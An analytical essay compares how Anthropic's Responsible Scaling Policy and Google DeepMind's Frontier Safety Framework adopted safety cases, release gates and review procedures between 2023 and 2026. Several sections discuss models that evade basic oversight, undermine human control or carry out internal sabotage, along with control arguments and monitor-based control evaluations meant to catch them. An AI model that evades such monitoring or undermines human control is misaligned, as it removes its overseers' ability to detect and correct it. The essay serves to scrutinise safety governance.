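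In the proposed process, one team writes the safety case, a separate internal team reviews and approves it, and senior managers then make the decision. Governments would support outside auditors, provide a secure way to receive safety cases, and encourage companies to share them. Later, governments might use the cases to check compliance with regulation.

The condition for release is weaker than it looks, because a company could meet it without persuading anyone outside. Buhl and colleagues want outsiders to take part, and stress that safety cases elsewhere have suffered from errors and confirmation bias when reviewers were not capable enough. But they call outside review a goal for a mature system and do not want companies to delay safety cases until it exists. They also say that an ethics board would be more independent than a company's safety team, but would probably have less time and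 less experience with the models.

Buhl and colleagues argue for using safety cases in regulation mostly because AI changes quickly, experts have little confidence in any particular set of precautions, and developers have better information than regulators. A fixed rule might therefore be wrong from the start or soon out of date. They add that only a few developers are at the frontier, and that these developers have the resources to do the work. They acknowledge that rules also have advantages, since the public can read them, regulators can enforce them more consistently, and compliance often costs less. They suggest adding specific rules where the risks are better understood.

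They split the objection that the science is not ready into two problems. One is that nobody has agreed on how to write or judge a safety case for AI. They argue that developers should start anyway, because writing cases is how the methods will improve, but that decision-makers should not rely on the results until the methods are more robust. This seems to conflict with the recommendation to make a reviewed case a condition for release, but the two are compatible if passing review is necessary for release and never enough by itself to justify it.

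The other problem is that nobody knows how to make some future systems safe. They reply that a developer unable to produce an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system should not deploy it. They partly address the worry about a ban by suggesting a narrower case, since a developer that cannot defend releasing a model to everyone might still be able to defend specific uses of it. They also think existing tests may be good enough to support inability arguments for 2024 systems, so the rule need not have blocked every release at the time.

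### Demands to look for in the policies

The proposals contain five demands, and a policy's wording can meet some without meeting the others. For example, a company might promise a written safety case but keep the right to release a model without one.

| Demand | What the policy would have to say | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Written case | The developer will write an argument that connects its evidence to a stated level of acceptable risk, and will not just report test results | Clymer and colleagues; Bengio and colleagues; Buhl and colleagues |
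| Burden on the developer | If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer must treat the model as unsafe | *AI Risk Skepticism*; Bengio and colleagues; Wasil and colleagues |
| Release gate | The developer will not deploy the model until a named reviewer has accepted the case | Wasil and colleagues, with a regulator as reviewer; Buhl and colleagues, with an internal team |
| Independent review | People outside the company will see the case or the main evidence and can object | Clymer and colleagues; Bengio and colleagues; Anderson-Samways and colleagues, for test results |
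| Updating | The developer will revise the case after release, and will restrict or withdraw the model if the argument fails | Clymer and colleagues; Buhl and colleagues, for the revisions |

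## What Anthropic's policy said from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic first used the phrase "affirmative case" in September 2023, thirteen months before its policy required one. The phrase appears near the end of version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, where Anthropic speculated about ASL-4 to guide early preparation. Anthropic thought models at that level might call for enough progress in safety research to make an "affirmative case" that the models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. It believed that affirmative evidence of safety was generally not possible at the time. The affirmative case was therefore a research goal in 2023, and Anthropic relied on tests to decide whether it could keep training a model.

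### Version 1.0: tests that trigger a pause

Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic wanted the tests to give early warning, and aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the warning level and the level of real concern. If a model was just below the warning level at one check, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next and would still have to grow by another half to reach the level of real concern.

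If a test indicated that a model might be close to ASL-3 and the ASL-3 protections were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyze the risk. If it decided that the test had been too conservative, it could resume training only after confirming that the model was not close to ASL-3, writing new tests, and updating the public policy with board approval. If the model was close, training would stay paused until the protections were in place.

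Anthropic therefore bore the burden of proof only after a test had given a warning. Until then training continued, as in the scheme ARC Evals published a week later. The sixfold gap left some room for error, but only if Anthropic could measure the gap and the tests could reveal what the model could do.

### Version 2.0: the required showing

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October, made the affirmative case a routine document. It set two capability thresholds. A model would cross the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would cross the AI research threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic defined the speed-up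 as two years of average progress in one year, or roughly a thousandfold rise in effective compute.

A model needed a full assessment if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last model to receive one, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had built up. Other models needed no further testing, and so no written case. For a model that did need one, Anthropic had to show that it was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". This required showing had four criteria:

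1. Threat models: Anthropic makes a compelling case that it has mapped the most likely and most consequential ways for the model to contribute to a catastrophe, and that it has not left out any that carry substantial risk.
2. Evaluations: It runs tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. It also explains why the tests gave the results they did, and checks that those results are not caused by a flaw in the test.
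3. Elicitation: It demonstrates that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's cannot get sufficiently useful results from the model. They have to test versions without safety training, because an attacker might jailbreak the model or steal it.
4. Forecasting: It estimates informally how likely the results are to improve before the next full assessment.

A Capability Report would bring this evidence together and make "an affirmative case for why the Capability Threshold is sufficiently far away".

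These criteria cover most of what an inability argument needs. They address the link between the tests and real attacks, hidden ability, and how long the conclusion will remain true. The standard of proof is the weakest part, because Anthropic did not put a number on "unlikely" or on the "acceptable levels" of risk that its protections were meant to achieve. It also admitted that the forecasts would be very difficult to make given the state of research.

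Anthropic could use a simpler test to conclude that a model was below the AI research threshold, by showing that the model couldn't do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This is sensible, because a model that fails such tasks is unlikely to replace a researcher. But once models can do them, Anthropic would have to test for the full threshold.

### What happened if the showing failed

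If Anthropic could not show what the policy required, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It expected that there might be a substantial period when it could not show that its models were close to a threshold but also could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

Suppose a model passes a safety test that a dangerous model would also pass 80% of the time. Under version 1.0, training continues because the test hasn't triggered a warning. Under version 2.0, the result isn't strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous skill, so Anthropic should treat the model as dangerous until it has better evidence. Bengio and colleagues had asked for this burden of proof that May.

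The default did not by itself stop a release. Anthropic would upgrade the model's protections to ASL-3 and carry out a follow-up assessment to check that ASL-4 was unnecessary. If the ASL-3 protections are good enough, this response to a failed showing avoids the worry that a strict burden of proof would ban every powerful model. In October 2024, Anthropic had not yet written the thresholds for ASL-4, so the follow-up assessment had a gap.

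Anthropic would write a separate Safeguards Report on its protections, making an affirmative case that it had met the ASL-3 standard. To address misuse, it had to map the threats, build several layers of defense, and show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly. It also had to state in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk. For security, it had to identify likely attackers, plan audits, and protect the weights against most of those attackers.

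In 2023 Anthropic promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model until red-teaming found "no risk of catastrophe". Version 2.0 of the policy required red-teaming to demonstrate that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. A model could meet the new standard even if attackers occasionally obtained such information. Anthropic also had to draw a conclusion about attackers, which is closer to a safety claim than a report that the testers found nothing.

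If Anthropic could not show that its protections were sufficient, it would restrict deployment and further scaling. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve quicker or simpler interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance". Examples included blocking some of the model's answers and keeping its weights on an isolated network. If these were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights, though it thought this should rarely be necessary. The policy set no time limit on interim measures, and the two executives only had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The strictest part of the rule was that Anthropic would not train equally or more capable models until it had met the ASL-3 security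 standard.

### The case about misaligned goals

Version 2.0 also said Anthropic expected to require "a strong affirmative case (made with accountability for both the reasoning and implementation)" about the risk that a model at the AI research threshold would pursue goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic would work out the details once models could do the two-to-eight-hour software tasks.

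Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, supplied some of those details on 31 March. It split the threshold in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 if it could cause the dramatic speed-up. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic would write an affirmative case that "identifies the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals" and "explains how we have mitigated these risks to acceptable levels". "As relevant", the case would describe:

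- evidence about what the model can do
- evidence about its alignment
- protections such as monitoring
- Anthropic's overall reasoning

Anthropic made a further revision six weeks later, but left this passage as it was.

| Version | What the case had to be about | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | ASL-4 models will not try to undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe | A guess about what ASL-4 would need |
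| 2.0, October 2024 | The risk of models pursuing misaligned goals | Expected at the AI research threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The most immediate risks from misaligned goals, and how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels | Promised at AI R&D-4, expected at AI R&D-5 |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Same as version 2.1 | Same as version 2.1 |

Anthropic made the requirement firmer in 2025. It said it would write the case, whereas before it had only expected to need one. But it dropped the word "strong" and the reference to accountability.

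The claim had also changed since 2023. The 2023 research goal was to argue that a model would not try to undermine safety measures. This is a trustworthiness argument, and it needs evidence about the model's goals. The 2025 wording is about the risk that remains after protections, so a control argument could satisfy it. For example, Anthropic could concede that a model might have bad goals and argue that monitoring would catch it before it did serious harm. This requirement is less ambitious than the 2023 research goal but more realistic, since nobody knew how to verify a model's goals.

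Anthropic set four criteria for the required showing but none for the misalignment case, and it gave no deadline for finishing that case. It listed the case among the required safeguards and promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate measures, so the natural reading is that the case has to be made before training or deployment. But the rule for a failed safeguards showing refers to the ASL-3 criteria, and Anthropic did not state in the policy what it would do if it could not write a convincing misalignment case.

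Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, made this gap more important. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It justified the change partly by saying that the danger at AI R&D-4 generally comes from AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" rather than from stolen weights.

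Besides the affirmative case, Anthropic required only ASL-3 security at AI R&D-4. Protecting the weights from theft does little to prevent sabotage from inside, so if that is the main danger at this threshold, Anthropic would have to rely almost entirely on the affirmative case. If Anthropic had already adopted ASL-3 security because of the weapons threshold, the affirmative case would be the only new requirement for a model that reached AI R&D-4.

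In version 2.1, Anthropic also dropped its 2023 promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels, and that it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections. By then it had added higher thresholds for weapons and AI research, so it still had something to assess models against. Some readers nevertheless saw a broken commitment, and wondered how far they could rely on a promise that the company could drop in a later version.

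### Did the affirmative case replace firm triggers?

In the changelog to version 2.0, which credits safety-case methods as an inspiration, Anthropic stated that it now required an affirmative case "rather than using prespecified evaluations". Anthropic said that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be triggered well below the level of real concern, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also said the science was not mature enough to determine how large the gap between current models and a threshold should be, so it dropped the sixfold buffer as well.

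A critic on LessWrong thought this made the policy much worse. The critic said the old policy at least tried to tie action to test results, while the new one depended on the personal judgement of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, the new Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the new policy, the critic said, employees would design the tests as they went along and send a report to a chief executive with a strong commercial reason to release the model.

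Another reader replied that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and had not required Anthropic to design them before a training run. The reader added that the executives were approving or rejecting a report that already argued that a model was below the threshold, so they had gained a veto and could not simply declare a model safe. The critic agreed on both points and withdrew those parts of the complaint, but still thought the link between test results and action had weakened. Under the old policy, a model triggered the alarm for autonomous abilities by passing at least half the tasks, whereas under the new one the trigger was an internal judgement that outsiders could not see.

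In its 2023 policy, Anthropic described five test tasks in detail, such as building a fake copy of its own service to steal passwords for the real one, and writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended computers. But it called them examples and placeholders that would almost certainly change substantially. It published no tests for weapons because it was still working out the threat models with experts. The policy therefore had a numerical trigger for only one of its two kinds of risk, and that trigger was provisional.

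A firm trigger can also be inaccurate. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison of the old and new policies, noted that a model able to pass more than half of a large pool of similar tasks could easily pass only two out of a sample of five. If each task is an independent draw, a model that can pass exactly half the pool will pass two or fewer half the time, without setting off the trigger. A model that can pass 60% of the pool will do so about 32% of the time. Anthropic has to deal with this problem to make the required showing, because a test that misses so often is not strong evidence that a model lacks the ability.

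The reply is less convincing about the executives, because the policy gave them the "ultimate determination" and the people who wrote the report worked for them. If a team concluded that it could not make the case, nothing in the text protected it from pressure to try again. The critic also had a good point that outsiders could see less under version 2.0. Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to change a public document to set aside an alarm as too cautious, whereas version 2.0 let it revise its judgement internally and tell outsiders only what it chose to put in a summary.

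That public record was unreliable even before the rewrite. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the company's admission that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its latest evaluations without updating the policy. Anthropic said the old text was ambiguous about whether this change required an update, and that it believed the new tests were better.

Version 2.0 also changed what counted as ASL-3. Previously, passing half the autonomy tasks was enough to make a model ASL-3. Anthropic no longer believed that such abilities needed ASL-3 protections, so it turned this result into a "checkpoint" that led to more testing and faster preparation. The AI research threshold that replaced it was much higher. Although Anthropic took on a heavier burden of proof, the higher threshold made it easier to show that a model fell below it.

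A critic from SaferAI, Campos's organization, called the new policy weaker and vaguer. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepted that the wording was vaguer and the AI research threshold much higher, but did not think the security standard was weaker. Another commenter argued that the new security text was more specific about which attackers Anthropic had to stop and how it would check its defenses. The post's author came to agree that fixing exact measures in advance would waste resources and that more general commitments were better, though strong ones would require outside auditing.

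### Who approved the case

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* describes the new rules for protections as closer to a promise to make a safety case. It calls this acceptable because the right measures are hard to choose in advance. The post adds that the procedure for judging the case is therefore very important, and that Anthropic's amounted to little more than "CEO and RSO decide".

Under version 2.0, if the two executives decided to deploy a model, they had to share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. They did not need either body's approval. Internal teams gave feedback on each report but did not have to approve it, whereas Buhl and colleagues asked that same month for a separate internal team with the power to approve or reject a case.

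Anthropic promised to seek input from outside experts while it developed its assessments, and planned to use their feedback on a finished report mainly to improve its future methods. In high-stakes cases it would "likely" ask for feedback before deciding. An outside expert could therefore raise a serious objection after the model was on sale, and the policy did not oblige Anthropic to answer it. Anthropic would publish summaries of the reports with sensitive details removed.

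Anthropic would also commission a third party about once a year to check whether it had kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. The review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a Capability Report and sent it to the right people without assessing the report's argument. The former railway inspector who testified to Cullen had complained about audits of this kind.

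### The footnote on competitors

A footnote in version 2.0 made all these requirements conditional on what other companies did. If a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards. It reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic kept the footnote in versions 2.1 and 2.2.

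Under this reasoning, a safety case would only have to show that a model adds little risk to a world that is already dangerous. That is much easier than showing that the model's risk is acceptable, and it gets easier as other companies become more reckless. When Anthropic defined its safety levels in 2023, it refused to count other companies' language models as part of the background risk, because doing so could lead to a "race to the bottom".

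*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepts the idea behind the footnote but criticizes its wording. The post argues that a responsible company might be right to take even a large risk if doing so lowered the total risk, so the size of the company's own contribution should not be the deciding factor. It also calls for a much blunter public warning if Anthropic ever uses the exception, perhaps with an estimate of how many deaths its models would cause each year.

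In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post about the 2026 rewrite, an Anthropic employee writes that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That fairly describes the footnote, but the 2023 exception was much narrower. It applied to an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic would have used it only in consultation with government authorities.

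## What Google DeepMind's framework said from 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind wrote about safety cases five months before Anthropic began to require an affirmative case. The term "safety case" appears in version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 May 2024, but only as one option in a table that the company called illustrative. Google DeepMind made a safety case part of the required procedure in February 2025.

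### Version 1.0: one option in a table

Google DeepMind built the framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), its name for capability thresholds. The first set covered autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. A model would reach one of the biological levels, for example, if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time their effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It planned to design these "early warning evaluations" to alert it well before a model reached a CCL.

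After a warning, the company would draw up a response plan. If the right protections were not ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as writing more precise tests. The company aimed to have appropriate security in place before any model reached a CCL, and appropriate safeguards against misuse before deploying such a model.

The table of deployment safeguards had four levels, numbered 0 to 3. At level 1, Google DeepMind would apply the usual industry safeguards and red-team them periodically. At level 2, called "Safety case with red team validation", it would use a safety case to set a target for how robust the safeguards had to be, and deploy the model only after showing that they met it. Level 3 meant preventing all access to the dangerous ability, which the company described as an open research problem.

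Google DeepMind did not match any CCL to a deployment level, and left that for future work. A model could therefore reach a CCL without anyone having to write a safety case for it. The company also did not say who would approve a safety case.

### Version 2.0: a reviewed case before general release

In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which came out on 4 February, the company dropped the deployment levels. It took the process from level 2 and applied it to every CCL for misuse, a category that then included AI research:

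1. The company develops safeguards against the dangerous ability, such as safety training, filters and procedures for responding to misuse.
2. It tests how well they hold up and writes the assessment as a safety case. It works on the safeguards and the case together, so a weakness in the argument can lead to a better safeguard.
3. The "appropriate corporate governance body" decides whether the case is adequate for each CCL the model has reached.
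4. The company makes the model generally available only after that body has approved the case.
5. It keeps updating the case through red-teaming and new work on threats, and may update the safeguards too.

Google DeepMind defined a safety case as an "assessable argument" showing how the company had minimized severe risks to an "appropriate level". Its announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), uses "acceptable level" instead.

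As written, this was the release gate that Buhl and colleagues had asked for the previous October, with an internal reviewer, but it had two large gaps. "General availability" meant public release for production use without significant restrictions, so the company could offer a model to selected customers before anyone had reviewed a safety case. The company also didn't have to write a case for a model it judged to be below every CCL. By then, Anthropic's policy required a written argument for the equivalent judgment whenever a model needed a full assessment.

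Google DeepMind named three internal councils that might approve response plans: its own AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. It did not say which of them would review safety cases. It also softened its rule about pausing. In 2024 it said it "would" put work on hold or take other steps if protections were not ready, but now a response plan "may" include a hold. It warned that its adoption of the whole framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar rules.

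### Two safety cases for a deceptive model

Google DeepMind used "deceptive alignment" for the risk that an AI system purposefully undermines human control, though the term usually refers to a model that hides misaligned aims. It set two critical capability levels (CCLs) for this risk. A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further protections, the company cannot rule out that it will significantly undermine human control. It reaches Level 2 when the company cannot rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

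These definitions put the burden of proof on the developer, because a model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 if the developer can't rule out the danger. A misuse CCL instead depends on the model having a dangerous ability. Google DeepMind described two safety cases that a developer could make in turn. The first is an inability argument that the model is below Level 1. Once that fails, the developer needs a control argument that an automated monitor would catch the model misbehaving. The developer tests the monitor with a red-teaming exercise called a control evaluation. If the monitor fails, the model has reached Level 2.

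This part of the framework gave the most detail about what a safety case would argue, but it bound the company least, with much weaker commitments than for misuse. The company wrote that AI developers "should" write these cases and that it expected its own approach to take a similar form. No governance body had to approve a case before release, and for Level 2 the company offered only continuing research.

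### Version 3.0: some internal use needs a case

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 22 September 2025, extended the approval requirement to restricted releases. A governance function now had to approve the safety case before any external deployment of a model at a critical capability level (CCL).

The company also extended the review to large-scale internal deployments, but only for two CCLs:

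- **ML R&D acceleration level 1:** the company has used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate.
- **ML R&D automation level 1:** the model can fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost.

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that models at these levels might act without direction, and that developers would probably use them in their own AI work. A company can therefore create serious risk without releasing such a model to the public.

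The wording of the acceleration level makes this review less useful. In version 2.0, a model reached the equivalent level if it "can or has been used" to speed up progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. In version 3.0, the company kept only "has been used" and removed the number. Under a literal reading of version 3.0, a model reaches the level only after people have used it enough to speed up AI progress. By then, Google might already have deployed it widely inside the company with no safety case. Alert thresholds, which give warning before a model reaches a CCL, could prompt earlier protections, but they do not trigger the formal review. The automation level doesn't have this problem because it depends on what the model can do.

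Google DeepMind loosened several other parts of the framework:

- It called the section on misalignment "illustrative only" and removed the two safety cases from it, though a safety case for the AI research levels could take misalignment into account.
- It had promised in February to update safety cases after release. Now it "may" update them if monitoring shows a need, although material changes have to go back to the reviewers.
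- It removed the passage about putting development on hold, and stated that further development does not depend on having adequate deployment safeguards.
- It no longer named the three councils.

Google DeepMind also dropped the warning that its adoption of the framework might depend on other companies, but it allowed the safety case to consider competitors' models. If another company's public model has reached the same CCL and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind can cite that as a reason why releasing its own model adds little risk.

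### Version 3.1: the case becomes a supplement

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, added two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for risks of "significant but not severe" harm. One is for models that give people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of such harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other, called Stealth and Situational Awareness, has almost the same definition as the old Instrumental Reasoning Level 1.

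When a model can evade basic oversight, the company now has to assess the misalignment risk periodically, and the governance function has to accept the remaining risk before external deployment or high-risk internal use. The company does not have to write a safety case at this level. The framework no longer includes Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 or the two structured arguments about misalignment that the company had sketched in 2025.

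The rewritten risk-management section also changed the role of safety cases for CCLs. In versions 2.0 and 3.0, the assessment took the form of a safety case, and reviewers decided whether that case was adequate. In version 3.1, the main document is a "residual risk assessment", which estimates the risk left after all planned protections. For a model at a CCL, the company supplements this assessment with a safety case. Reviewers now consider both when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

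The new wording may be meant to apply one review process to both tiers while reserving the more demanding document for the more dangerous models. But it could also be read as a weaker requirement, in which the safety case is one input among several and reviewers could accept the risk without finding the case convincing. The earlier wording ruled that out.

For the two AI research levels, the framework now requires an approved safety case for "high-risk" internal deployments instead of large-scale ones. Google DeepMind defines high-risk deployments by what the model is used for, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. A small team using a model to rebuild Google's security systems would now need an approved case, while thousands of employees using it to draft emails would not.

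Version 3.1 was still the latest on 23 September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still assessed the new model against CCLs and TCLs.

### Taking a model through the current procedure

If early tests suggested that a new Google model could help a small group make a biological weapon, the relevant threshold would be CBRN uplift level 1. A model reaches this level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

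| Step | What Google DeepMind has promised | Firm or discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Assess its dangerous abilities before the first external deployment | Firm, except for low-risk releases (for example to a few trusted testers) whose risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached the level |
| Respond to a warning | Analyze how close the model is to the CCL and form a response plan | Firm, but the company sets the alert threshold and chooses what goes into the plan |
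| Decide whether the model has reached the CCL | Use test results, expert judgment and other evidence | Discretionary; if the answer is no, nobody has to write a safety case |
| Build safeguards and write the case | Test the safeguards, assess the remaining risk and add a safety case | Firm that a case must exist; discretionary as to its contents |
| Secure the weights | Meet the recommended security level, or judge that other security is adequate | Discretionary |
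| Get approval | Deploy externally only after the "appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk | Firm, but the company names neither the reviewer nor a numerical limit |
| Update after release | Send material changes to the case back for review | Firm once the case has changed; discretionary whether to revise it |
| Tell the government | Aim to share information if the model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | Discretionary |

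The framework does not specify who writes the safety case, an omission that matters more because of a staff move Google planned in 2026. According to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian news report that cites Quartz, Google planned to move 90 specialists who assess its models' risks from Google DeepMind to Global Affairs, its lobbying and public policy division, by early September. Several of them worried about losing their independence and their access to the models' developers. Helen King, the vice-president who leads the team, said that its work and access would not change.

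The approver is just as hard to identify. Version 3.1's new governance section is one paragraph long and names no council or executive. It describes legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalating problems. Outside experts may take part at earlier stages, but nobody outside Google has to see the safety case or agree with it.

If the reviewers reject the case, the company cannot deploy the model externally. The framework gives no further instructions. The developers could improve the safeguards and try again, or propose a smaller release, since the scope of a deployment counts in the assessment. For misuse, approval is required only for external deployment, so they could also keep training the model and using it inside Google. At the AI research levels, a rejection would also block high-risk internal use. The company has not promised to withdraw a released model if the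 reviewers reject a revised case.

Version 3.1 of the framework recommends a higher security standard for misuse risks but does not require it, although Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new edition as a commitment to that standard. The standard, Security Level 2+, starts from a level defined by the research organization RAND and adds protections against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. The company can also satisfy the security requirement by deciding that its security is adequate because it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

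### How much risk is acceptable?

Google DeepMind's definition of a safety case referred to an "appropriate" level of risk in 2025 and an "acceptable" one in 2026. Flynn and colleagues wrote of "manageable levels". Google DeepMind has not attached a probability or an amount of harm to any of these words. It lists considerations for the reviewers, such as how well the safeguards work, how wide the release is, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. It doesn't say how to weigh them, and it admits that its assessments will often involve subjective judgment.

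One change in 2026 did tighten the standard. Version 3.0 had given, as an example of good evidence, tests implying that safeguards made the risk "substantially lower" than it would be without them. That is a weak standard for a very dangerous model. If an unprotected model had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a thousand people, safeguards that cut the risk by 90% would leave a chance of one in 10,000, still a thousand times the limit that Buhl and colleagues used in their sketch. In version 3.1, the example is evidence that attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards. This is closer to what a safety case should establish, although version 3.1 doesn't put a number on "unlikely" either.

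The framework still includes the comparison with other companies' models, which can make a release acceptable without making the model any safer. Google DeepMind treats this comparison as an ordinary part of a misuse case, whereas Anthropic's footnote about competitors described an exception. Google DeepMind also does not have to tell the public when it relies on the comparison.

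## Whether the wording came from the outside advocates

If Anthropic and Google DeepMind took their wording from the researchers who campaigned for safety cases, readers can fairly hold the companies to what those researchers meant by it. Otherwise, the companies may never have meant to accept the demands those researchers attached to the wording.

Three things could have come from the outside advocates: the phrase "affirmative case", the method of arguing in writing that a model is safe, and the release gate, which holds a model back until reviewers accept the argument. Each may have a different origin. The public evidence consists of dates, acknowledgements, citations and the names of people who worked with both the advocates and the companies. Dates can only rule out a source, because a policy published after a paper may not have drawn on it.

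| Date | Company policies | Researchers and governments |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic describes an "affirmative case" as a research goal | |
| 26 September 2023 | | ARC Evals publishes its scheme for scaling policies |
| 24 October 2023 | | Bengio and colleagues publish the first version of their consensus paper |
| 6 March 2024 | | Clymer and colleagues explain how to build a safety case for AI |
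| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind lists a safety case as one option | |
| 20 May 2024 | | Bengio and colleagues ask for safety cases in *Science* |
| May 2024 | | Sixteen companies make safety commitments at a summit in Seoul |
| June 2024 | | Wasil and colleagues propose "affirmative safety" |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic requires a written affirmative case | |
| October 2024 | | Buhl and colleagues ask for a release gate |
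| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind adopts a release gate | |

### The phrase "affirmative case"

Anthropic used the phrase five weeks before the consensus paper was published and more than five months before Clymer and colleagues' proposal, so neither publication can be the source, although earlier conversations could be. Wasil and colleagues used the word "affirmative" nine months after Anthropic did, so if either took the word from the other, the advocates took it from Anthropic.

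In its first policy, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". It said its commitments were in the spirit of a framework that ARC Evals and Paul Christiano were developing, and of government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. It had also consulted Christiano and ARC Evals about its tests for autonomous abilities. Outsiders clearly influenced the policy as a whole. But ARC Evals, the adviser Anthropic credited most clearly, published a scheme a week later that relied on warning signs rather than on a written safety case.

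Anthropic used the phrase "affirmative case" in a sentence about its own research. It hoped for enough progress in interpretability (the study of how models work internally), alignment training and evaluations to make such a case. The links on that page go to Anthropic's own research pages and to ARC Evals. Anthropic put the phrase in quotation marks, perhaps because it had borrowed the phrase or was using it loosely. The phrase isn't distinctive. In formal debating, the affirmative case is the argument for the motion, and two groups could easily have picked it up separately.

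In version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, the only link on the page that sets the AI research threshold goes to Bengio and colleagues' consensus paper. On that page, Anthropic warned that a model at the threshold could bring rapid and unpredictable advances, and said it expected to need a strong affirmative case about misaligned goals. Anthropic may have meant the link to support the warning, which would credit the paper only for describing the danger, or the affirmative case, which would credit it for the method. Even the second reading wouldn't explain where the phrase came from, because Anthropic had used it before any version of the paper was public. Since Anthropic never names the paper in the policy or discusses its argument, the link shows little more than that the policy's writers knew of it.

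The phrase therefore most likely came from Anthropic itself or from discussions around ARC Evals' framework. Nothing in the public record connects it to the people who later campaigned for safety cases.

### The method

By contrast, at least three proposals for safety cases were already public when Anthropic adopted the method in October 2024, replacing fixed tests with a written case. The company called its new processes "inspired by safety case methodologies".

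This is a direct statement of influence, but the method it credits is decades old. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described safety case methodologies as common in "high-reliability industries". Buhl and colleagues take their definition from a 2007 UK Ministry of Defence standard, and Anthropic could have learned the method from a similar source. The policy links to a report on protecting model weights and to estimates of how fast AI training improves, but not to Clymer and colleagues' paper or to *Affirmative safety*. Anthropic also thanks "many external groups" for their guidance without naming them.

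The timing is consistent with outside influence but is weak evidence for it. At least one proposal for AI safety cases existed by March 2024, so any later policy would have come after it whether or not the policy's writers had read it.

Anthropic also had practical reasons for the change. In its first year under the old policy, it finished one set of tests three days late and found that standard techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, might have slightly improved the results of some tests. It concluded that it needed more flexibility. In the changelog to version 2.0, Anthropic added that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods.

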